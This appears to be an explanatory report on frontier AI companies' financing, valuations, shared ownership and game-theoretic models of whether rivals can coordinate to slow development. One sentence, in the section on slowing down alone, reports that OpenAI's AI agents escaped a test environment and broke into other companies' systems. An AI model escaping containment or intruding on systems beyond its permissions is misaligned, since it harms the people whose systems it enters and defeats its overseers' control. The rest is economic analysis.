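# Capital concentration in frontier AI companies and its effect on incentives to coordinate

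## How frontier AI companies are financed and what coordination between them means

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and later merged into SpaceX, his rocket company. Training and running their models takes vast amounts of computing capacity, called compute, and the companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, largely to pay for it.

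A growing number of people inside frontier AI companies think AI may be advancing too fast to be safe. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken in favor of slowing down if their rivals do too. That would be a form of coordination, which means two or more developers limiting their pace or sharing safety work on the understanding that the others will do the same. Whether this happens depends partly on what each company stands to lose by it, and therefore on how each company is financed. Does more capital strengthen the reasons to coordinate, weaken them, or leave them unchanged?

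### Where the money comes from

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | Main source of funds | Money raised | Latest valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Private funding rounds | $122 billion committed in March 2026; $11 billion to $15 billion in November | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic | Stock market listing in November 2026 | About $141 billion before the listing; $117.6 billion in the listing and a private sale alongside it | About $1.5 trillion at the listing price; near $2 trillion at the December 1 share price |
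| xAI | Merger into SpaceX, then SpaceX's listing in June 2026 | $75 billion, or about $85.7 billion with extra shares, for all of SpaceX | $250 billion for xAI at the merger; above $2 trillion for all of SpaceX after its first day of trading |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's profits | No separate figure | No separate price |
| Meta | Profits from its other businesses | No separate figure | No separate price for its AI work |

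In a funding round, a company sells new shares to private investors at an agreed price. That price multiplied by the total number of the company's shares is its valuation, the implied price of the whole company. In March OpenAI (2026) closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion. Post-money means that the valuation includes the new cash, so the investors were valuing the existing business at $730 billion and buying about 14 percent of the enlarged one. Some of the committed capital was promised subject to conditions.

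Companies and investors negotiate valuations. In September investors were offering OpenAI $1.2 trillion and the company wanted $1.5 trillion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). They settled on $1.25 trillion. The first $11 billion arrived in November, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relayed the higher figure of $15 billion from CNBC. Either sum buys roughly one percent of the company, and the valuation extrapolates from that price to the 99 percent that did not change hands. A trillion-dollar valuation is therefore a poor guide to how much a company can spend, though a better one to how much its owners think they have to lose.

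Private investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company fails or sells for a low price, these investors get their money back before holders of common shares get anything. Founders and employees mostly hold common shares. The headline valuation applies the price of the newest, best-protected shares to every share, so it tends to overstate what the company is worth.

In a listing, or initial public offering, a company sells common shares to the public, and those shares then trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus, Form S-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on June 1 and made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public in October. Existing holders can also sell shares in an offering, so the company may not receive all the money. Anthropic (2026) closed its offering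 on November 20, raising $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion. Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of stock at the same price, $83 a share.

That price implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have the right to receive later, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic融资1,073亿美元 打破SpaceX上市时创造的纪录* (2026). In February the valuation was $380 billion, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026). Once a company lists, the market revises its valuation every day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts the shares at roughly $82 in late November and above $110 on December 1. If the share count did not change, Anthropic's valuation rose by about $500 billion in a week, but the company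 received no cash from that gain.

SpaceX had recently merged with xAI when it listed and raised $75 billion, a record at the time, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to about $85.7 billion (Anadolu Ajansı, *SpaceX'in halka arz büyüklüğü ek satış opsiyonuyla 85,7 milyar dolara ulaştı*, 2026). Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company plans to spend the money on rockets and satellites as well as AI compute, so the whole sum should not be counted as AI funding.

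SpaceX's valuation has the same problem, because it covers a rocket and satellite business as well as the AI laboratory inside it. The offer price valued the company at $1.77 trillion (Mawson, *Elon Musk raises his $75bn in world record listing*, 2026), and the first day of trading took it past $2 trillion (Space Daily, *SpaceX went public on Friday in the largest stock market debut*, 2026). The closest figure to a price for xAI alone is the $250 billion that the merger attributed to it. In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) compared that with estimated annual revenue of $3.2 billion, a multiple of 78. Anthropic's multiple at the time was about 20. Musk ran both of the merging companies, so the $250 billion is a less reliable measure of xAI's value than a price paid by outside buyers would be.

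Google and Meta pay for AI out of the profits of their large existing businesses, chiefly advertising, and can borrow against those profits. Their shareholders can still sell if they dislike the spending, but neither company has to persuade a new group of investors every few months to keep its AI lab open.

Much of these companies' spending is on a fixed schedule. A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for compute in future years, often whether or not the buyer uses it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion or more for cloud services, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments by July, according to a figure from The Information repeated in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).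 Anthropic's total is about two to three times all the money it has raised from investors. The rest has to come from customers, many of whom can leave at short notice, or from more fundraising. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

### What concentration can mean

"Capital concentration" can refer to the number of developers, the number of investors, or the overlap between rival companies' investors. These can vary independently, and they affect coordination differently.

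An agreement among five companies is easier to reach and police than one among fifty, and the size of the compute bills suggests that few newcomers can afford to join. According to PitchBook's figures for June, Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue, was valued at $32 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. Customers have also concentrated, at least in some markets. Rolfes credits Claude with 54 percent of business use of AI for coding. But funding totals are weak evidence of how many companies can reach the frontier. Chinese developers are closing the gap with models that anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A slowdown that covered only the best-funded American companies would leave those developers out.

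Three companies agreed to provide 90 percent of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round, although its March announcement named more than two dozen backers and it raised over $3 billion from individuals. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of Amazon's share, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. A few investors of this size could make a slowdown very expensive by withholding money, or could make one easier by agreeing to wait. Anthropic's listing suggests less concentration, since more than three quarters of the $119.5 billion came from the public offering, though seven companies still account for a large share.

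The overlap between frontier AI companies lies in who their investors, suppliers and banks are, rather than in how much each contributes. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in several competitors. Google's stake in Anthropic is cross-ownership, because Google also builds frontier models. OpenAI lists Google's cloud service among its providers, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, the owner of xAI. In June, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on the planned listings of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

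An investor who owns part of two rivals loses something whenever one hurts the other, which in principle gives that investor a reason to prefer less intense competition. Shared ownership does not prove that any investor acts on that reason, or could. The stock that the seven companies bought alongside Anthropic's listing carries almost no voting rights. A supplier that also owns shares may have more leverage through its contracts than through those shares, and a supplier that sells chips to every competing company profits from a faster race.

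### What developers might agree to do

Proposals for coordination range from signing a letter to stopping work, and a company's willingness to do one is weak evidence of its willingness to do another.

A joint pause, in which the participants temporarily halt the training or release of more capable models, is the most expensive form of coordination. The companies would still earn revenue from existing products, but they would also have to keep paying for the compute they had contracted. According to Kahn's account of the prospectus, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Four fifths of that spending therefore went to the kind of work a training pause would interrupt. Anthropic could use some of the idle capacity to serve customers if it had enough of them.

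A joint limit on pace, or pacing, lets development continue at a lower speed. Its cost depends on how strict the limit is, and companies with high valuations can face that cost early because investors have already paid for growth that has yet to happen. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times its level in mid-2026. The valuation has since risen by more than half. A limit that made such growth look unlikely would cut the share price at once, even if the company lost no customers that year. Pacing is also harder to check than a pause, because the parties must agree on how to measure speed.

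Developers give up far less by sharing safety research and test results than by stopping training. Sharing takes staff time and reveals some secrets, and an alarming test result may frighten customers. Developers give up more when a safety technique also makes a model more useful, because sharing it helps a rival improve its product.

AI companies give up almost nothing at the time when they jointly support regulation. Compliance costs come later, if the law passes, and competitors bear them too, which is much of the appeal. A rule may even help the largest companies if smaller ones find it harder to comply. By the time of Axios' report, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped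 shape the wording. This is real evidence of concern, but weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up, because a law that does not yet exist places no burden on the company.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found a similar pattern in Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he interprets it to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's) on its own, but will adopt the other parts of pacing only if the whole industry does. This split is roughly what one would expect, since letting in assessors is a smaller burden than slowing down.

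### Why no developer says it can slow down alone

The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does. So both testify, and both spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

Suppose two AI developers can each slow down or press on, and both would rather slow down together than race, because a race makes a disaster more likely. If only one slows down, it loses customers, staff and investors to the other, and the world is not much safer. Each company therefore does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, so they race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

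The petition's signers, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describe their situation in nearly these terms. They wrote that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure." American companies and officials add that a slowdown at home would give China the lead. All of these are interested parties, and a company that simply wanted to race would say the same thing. The signers, as employees, also do not set company policy.

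Rolfes estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of six to twelve months, and that customers stay for longer because switching suppliers is troublesome. If that is right, a company can pause for a few weeks without losing much, but could lose its lead if it paused for a year. OpenAI halted its model training this summer after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. The claim that no company can slow down alone is therefore too strong, though it is more plausible for a slowdown that lasts.

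The dilemma also depends on what the companies want. A developer that expects to win the race safely does not prefer a joint slowdown, and no promise from a rival will change that. One that fears disaster enough would slow down if it could be sure the others were doing the same, but it has no way to check.

Capital could change any of these calculations. A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a great deal to lose from a catastrophe or a public backlash, and one with cash in hand can survive a slow year. Anthropic still held $131 billion before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count. But delay would hurt companies that have signed compute contracts and whose shareholders have already paid for future growth. The money may also make little difference. Google and Meta can pay for AI without selling shares, and if they would press on regardless, OpenAI and Anthropic would face much the same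 rivals however they had raised their funds.

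## A simple model of racing, valuations and shared ownership

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company chooses whether to slow down or press on, but the dilemma does not specify how much either choice is worth. Several formal models of AI races do. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

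### Giving up safety to win

Each team in the model has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

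Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, where s is the chance that the project succeeds and e is how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

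The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

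Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table, and less enmity always reduces the danger. More teams can make the race safer only when μ is well above 1, so that skill counts for much more than risk-taking, and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

Surprisingly, the race in the 2013 model is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second team. If its lead in capability is Δ, it can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, so a winner with a narrow lead takes few precautions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this result. In its model of states racing for a dangerous military technology, revealing rivals' capabilities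 pushes risk up, but also pushes it down because the states may discover that they are far apart. In the 2013 model, that would mean a large Δ and a safer race.

Capital could make such a race safer or more dangerous. High costs keep the number of teams down, which usually makes the race safer. But money also buys compute, and a second-placed company that raises enough to catch up shrinks Δ. The size of the prize has no effect in the model. In a disaster, a team loses exactly the prize it hoped to win, so multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves every choice the same.

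The model omits most of a company's financial concerns. Teams have no investors, their capability is determined by chance, and they choose only once, so they can't respond to one another.

### When the size of the prize matters

A hypothetical example, not taken from any published model, shows when a higher valuation does change the decision to race. Its numbers are illustrative. Two companies split a market worth V equally. If only one races, it takes a share k of V from its rival. Each company that races also adds h to both companies' expected losses (possible losses multiplied by their probability).

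A company that races while its rival paces gains kV and loses h. If the rival is racing, the company avoids losing kV by racing too, but loses an additional h. So whatever the rival does, a company does better by racing whenever kV is greater than h. But when both race, the gains cancel and each company ends up 2h worse off than if both had paced.

Let k be 0.1 and h be $50 billion. In a market worth $400 billion, racing gains $40 billion and costs $50 billion, so neither company races. In a market worth $2,000 billion the gain is $200 billion and the cost is still $50 billion. The tipping point is $500 billion. One company's payoffs in the larger market, in billions of dollars, are:

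| | Rival paces | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company paces | 1,000 | 750 |
| Company races | 1,150 | 900 |

The example depends on h staying at $50 billion while the market grows fivefold. If h also grew fivefold, to $250 billion, racing would still not be worthwhile. In general, if h is a fixed fraction of V, V cancels out of the comparison.

This objection is strongest for the disasters that advocates of a slowdown fear most. A catastrophe that destroys both companies would wipe out the full value of each, so a more valuable company has more to lose. Even so, a company that counted only its own losses could accept a large risk. With k = 0.1, racing against a rival that paces would raise its share of the market from 50 to 60 percent, which is worth doing unless it adds more than a one-in-six chance of losing everything. Smaller harms do not necessarily grow with the company's value.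 A fine set in dollars deters a company worth $2 trillion less than one worth $400 billion. Harm to people outside the two companies does not count in h unless a court or regulator penalizes the company for it or the managers choose to take it into account.

### Newer models of prizes and budgets

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes between the value each developer keeps whoever leads the market and a prize that goes only to the commercial leader. A catastrophe wipes out both, so doubling them changes nothing, as in the 2013 model, but their relative size matters a great deal.

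In Gan's main case, three developers race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the developers limited research to the level that is best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent. In this case, the prize makes up half of the developers' combined value. If it makes up only a quarter, they cut the share of compute they use for capability research when racing from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the risk from racing falls to 49 percent. If it makes up three quarters, that share rises to the model's ceiling of 95 percent and the risk rises to 81 percent.

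How a rising valuation affects a company's speed therefore depends on why it rises. In Gan's model, a company slows down if its existing business is growing, because it has more to protect, but speeds up if investors are betting that it will beat its rivals. Anthropic's June valuation required revenue to grow sevenfold, which sounds like a bet on beating rivals, though some of that growth could come from a market that expands for every developer.

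Gan's percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of the contest until three developers in the model chose to race at that speed. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, the best joint limit still reduces it by 21 percentage points. The model leaves out revenue earned along the way, holds safety spending fixed, and assumes that no developer can run out of money.

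*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models money as a resource firms spend rather than a prize they win. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety as it races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra money can make AGI safer because each firm can afford more safety work alongside faster development. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

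In this model, whether capital makes a race more dangerous depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below a threshold. None of the other models addresses the question as directly. It is still unclear which side of the threshold the actual industry is on. The model also takes budgets as given, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to raise theirs from investors, who may give more to the company that is ahead.

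These two models also differ on whether one company can start a slowdown. According to UChicago News, competitors should slow down too if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's main case, they slow down only partly. When one of the three developers slows to the best joint pace on its own, its rivals cut the share of their compute used for research from 50 to 35 percent. This achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

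Competition among an AI developer's customers can favor safety when those customers bear the cost of accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a developer sells access to its model to other businesses, which pay more for a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally leads to more safety investment. This result is not about developers racing one another.

Companies may also want to slow down for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares how often AI companies would release new models under different arrangements. A cartel maximizing joint profit would release them less often than competing firms would, because much of the gain from a release comes at a rival's expense. A planner who also counted the benefit to customers would want more releases than competition produces. A joint slowdown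 could therefore raise profits and leave customers worse off, even if its members believed it was for safety.

### Pacing as a repeated game

Companies can watch what a rival does and respond. Suppose that the amounts in the $2,000 billion example recur every period, and that both companies pace until one of them breaks the agreement, after which both race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. The company that breaks the agreement earns $1,150 billion instead of $1,000 billion in that period, a gain of $150 billion, but only $900 billion in every later period, a loss of $100 billion each time.

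Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of a dollar due next period. The future losses are worth 100δ/(1 − δ) billion dollars today, which equals the $150 billion gain when δ is 0.6. Pacing therefore holds if δ is at least 0.6.

If a period is a year, that condition is easy to meet. A company that discounts the future by 10 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.91. But it must also allow for the chance that it will not survive long enough to be punished. If it thinks it has only a 60 percent chance of surviving the year, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.55, and the agreement breaks down.

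A fundraising deadline can have this effect on a company that needs the money to survive. Losses in later years matter little to a company that may close before then. The temptation also grows, because releasing a better model this month may determine whether investors fund the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of AI start-ups probably feel pressure to survive as well as to win, despite their companies' high valuations. A large cash reserve would ease the pressure to survive.

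Slow detection is just as damaging to coordination. If a rival takes two periods to notice cheating, the company that cheats collects the extra $150 billion twice, and δ must be at least 0.77 for coordination to hold. If detection takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.88.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a fuller model of pacing between two firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, while a safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low enough, permanent pacing cannot hold, because either firm would gain by racing whatever its rival did. If the risk is high enough, racing regardless of the situation is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate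 levels of risk, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

In that middle range, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that trusts its rival to pace has no incentive to race. But trust is essential. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. Both firms would have done better by pacing together.

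Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new models until release. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival finds out, and for intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay. Their result is compatible with the 2013 finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in that model choose only once and so cannot use what they learn to punish a cheat.

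A company's valuation again does not affect the result, since a disaster destroys whatever the company is worth. The result depends on how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The model leaves out investors and does not let firms speed up safety research by spending more on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two equal players racing to AGI, also fixes the rate at which they learn to make AI safe.

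People playing a simplified AI race respond to one another much as the players in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players based their choices on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, the company that has fallen behind is the most likely to break an agreement. Such an experiment is weak evidence of how a board would act with billions of dollars of other people's money at stake.

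### Shared owners

Cross-ownership gives a company a direct reason to care about its rival's losses. In the two-firm example, suppose a company counts each dollar its rival gains or loses as w dollars of its own. Racing still brings it kV − h, but it now subtracts w times the rival's loss of kV + h. So it has an incentive to race only when kV(1 − w) is greater than h(1 + w). In the $2,000 billion market, w would have to reach 0.6 to remove that incentive.

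A minority shareholding has a much smaller effect. A company that owns a tenth of its rival has a w of about 0.1, which raises the tipping point only from $500 billion to about $611 billion. The shareholding helps somewhat more in the repeated game, where the discount factor needed for pacing falls from 0.6 to about 0.53. If the rival owns no shares in return, its own incentive to race doesn't change.

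Common ownership could have a similar effect through outside investors. *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) sets out the theory's assumptions: softer competition raises the competitors' profits, owners care about their whole portfolio, and managers take those owners' interests into account. Investors could soften competition without giving instructions, by not pushing managers to compete or by accepting pay packages for them that depend little on the company's performance.

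The best-known evidence comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) found that ticket prices rose on routes where the competing airlines came to have more owners in common. One test used the fund manager BlackRock's purchase of a rival, Barclays Global Investors, which increased shared ownership on some routes and not on others. Prices rose more on the routes where it increased.

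Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, dispute this. The measure of common ownership combines data on who owns the airlines with each airline's market share on a route, so they replaced one part at a time with placebo data. The link to prices remained when they used real market shares and placebo owners, but disappeared when they used real owners and placebo market shares. They concluded that market shares produced the link and that ownership probably did not.

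Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects..."*, found a flaw in that test. When an airline left a route, the critics set its market share to zero without adjusting the others. On a route that two airlines had split equally, the shares, which the test was meant to hold fixed, then added up to only 50 percent. With a corrected measure, changes in ownership did predict changes in price, and more strongly than in the original study.

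That seems a good answer to the placebo test, but researchers still dispute how much control shareholders really have. At least one major airline was in bankruptcy during half of the quarters studied, and Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they assumed that shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. Tecu replies that the effect becomes stronger if those periods are left out. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reviews studies of several industries, including banking, pharmaceuticals and venture capital, and reports evidence that shared ownership can raise prices and reduce the entry of new firms. Tecu also co-wrote the original airline study, so the review is not neutral.

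Even if the effect on fares is real, it does not by itself show that shared ownership would slow AI development. The closest parallel is Tecu's hypothetical example of a legal cartel that includes every firm in an industry. All shareholders would favor the cartel, but those who owned shares in several members would gain more and would do more to maintain it. Tecu also notes that an investor with shares in related industries may prefer airlines to compete harder and charge less. Similarly, a chip supplier that owns shares in the AI developers it sells to could prefer them to compete harder.

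## OpenAI's funding rounds and the need to keep raising money

OpenAI has had to ask investors for more money every year since 2024, and some investors set conditions on how the company is owned and how it distributes its profits.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it could not sell shares in itself. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary to help pay for its research, according to CSET (2024), a policy research center at Georgetown University. The nonprofit owned and oversaw the subsidiary, whose investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in (techyes, 2024).

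The subsidiary's valuation then rose quickly. Share sales valued it at just under $30 billion in April 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024, according to *OpenAI asks for money and demands fealty* (Wood, 2024). By October 2024 it was valued at $157 billion, and experts interviewed for *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) said the company might have outgrown its nonprofit parent.

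In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh both a stated public purpose and shareholders' financial interests. The company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, have the same mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) put the company's valuation at $500 billion in January 2026. Within a month, investors had agreed to value it at $730 billion, not counting the new money they were putting in.

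| Round | Amount | Valuation including new money | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| March to December 2025 | $41 billion | $300 billion | $20 billion of SoftBank's offer depended on restructuring |
| February to March 2026 | $122 billion committed | $852 billion | $35 billion from Amazon depended on a listing or an undisclosed milestone |
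| September 2026, still open in December | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | None reported |

### Conditions attached to the money

Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors in the 2024 round had a right to a refund. This was possible because they had bought convertible debt, a loan that later turns into shares, according to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*. Repaying the $6.6 billion would have cost OpenAI more than the roughly $5 billion it expected to lose that year.

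In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or early 2026 in some circumstances. The waterfall is the order in which a company's owners receive its profits. In effect, OpenAI had to replace its unusual profit rights with something closer to ordinary shares to receive the full investment.

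OpenAI reorganized in October, and SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its share on December 26, as it announced in *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion, according to TechInformed.

OpenAI's board could still have refused to restructure, but the company would have lost $20 billion in new money and might also have had to return the $6.6 billion from 2024. The directors were deciding who should benefit if OpenAI succeeds in building AGI, and the funding conditions tied that decision to whether the company could pay its bills.

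The timing is consistent with the money having driven the restructuring, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI was already considering becoming a public benefit corporation before the 2024 round closed. Investors may have demanded something its managers wanted anyway, in which case the deadlines mainly made it harder for a director with doubts to object.

Amazon's 2026 condition bears more directly on a slowdown. Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met." Its regulatory filings mention a milestone that could require it to pay the rest within five business days, but GeekWire found that the description of the milestone is redacted. The Verge and others have speculated that it is AGI. If the milestone is a level of capability, slowing down would delay the $35 billion, which is 29 percent of the $122 billion round.

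Amazon must also buy the remaining $35 billion of shares if OpenAI files confidentially for a stock market listing and then notifies it, according to a copy of GeekWire's report on the blog Climateer Invest (2026). Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI made such a filing in June. OpenAI could then have called for the money without reaching the milestone, if it met the deal's other conditions, some of which Amazon also redacted. So the contract gives OpenAI less reason to hurry its research than the milestone alone would, and more reason to prepare for a listing.

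SoftBank attached no such milestone to the $30 billion it promised in 2026. Its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion, due on April 1, July 1 and October 1, subject to customary closing conditions. Fixed payment dates put much less pressure on a company to release anything than a milestone does.

Some funding conditions turn out not to matter. In 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital obtained an option to invest another $1 billion at the $157 billion valuation if OpenAI met a revenue goal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. But Muppidi reported in *OpenAI's User Targets; General Catalyst's Bigger Seed Bet* that Thrive invested in the 2025 round on the same terms as everyone else.

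### Asking investors not to back rivals

In the 2024 round, OpenAI asked investors not to fund competitors, including Musk's xAI. A person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that OpenAI offered investors shares but wanted them closely involved, "so you can't commit to our competitors." ITPro's headline says OpenAI would stop investors from funding rivals, but Windows Central cites reports that there was no binding agreement.

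A company can make such a request when investors want more shares than it is selling. In August 2025 OpenAI raised $8.3 billion as part of that year's round, and investors offered five times that amount. It gave some early backers less than they wanted to make room for new ones, according to Fortune (2025).

The request did not keep investors away from rivals for long. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both OpenAI shareholders, were expected to invest in Anthropic. OpenAI named both firms among its investors a month later, so it evidently did not shut them out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains that venture capital firms used to consider it a conflict of interest to back direct competitors, but few large funds now want to admit that they missed both companies.

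Despite the request, many of OpenAI's owners now also have stakes in its rivals. According to the theory of common ownership, this gives them a reason to prefer softer competition. But during a funding round, shared investors can make competition fiercer, because they can compare the companies directly and move their money. In April, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the FT that OpenAI's valuation was hard to defend when Anthropic's most recent one was only $380 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Question Valuation Amid Anthropic Competition*.

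### The autumn 2026 round

In September OpenAI began seeking $30 billion, and six people told the FT that it wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Reuters put the figure at $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic was due to list in mid-November, and OpenAI wanted to finish raising money before then. 赵's *报道：OpenAI 计划在Anthropic上市前加快融资步伐*, a Chinese-language account of an October Reuters story, describes an unusually fast timetable. OpenAI met pension-style long-term funds and sovereign wealth funds in the same week that Anthropic held its own investor event. One motive, according to Reuters' sources, was that those funds might otherwise put more of their money into Anthropic's listing. OpenAI also wanted to avoid direct comparison with the figures Anthropic would disclose, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*.

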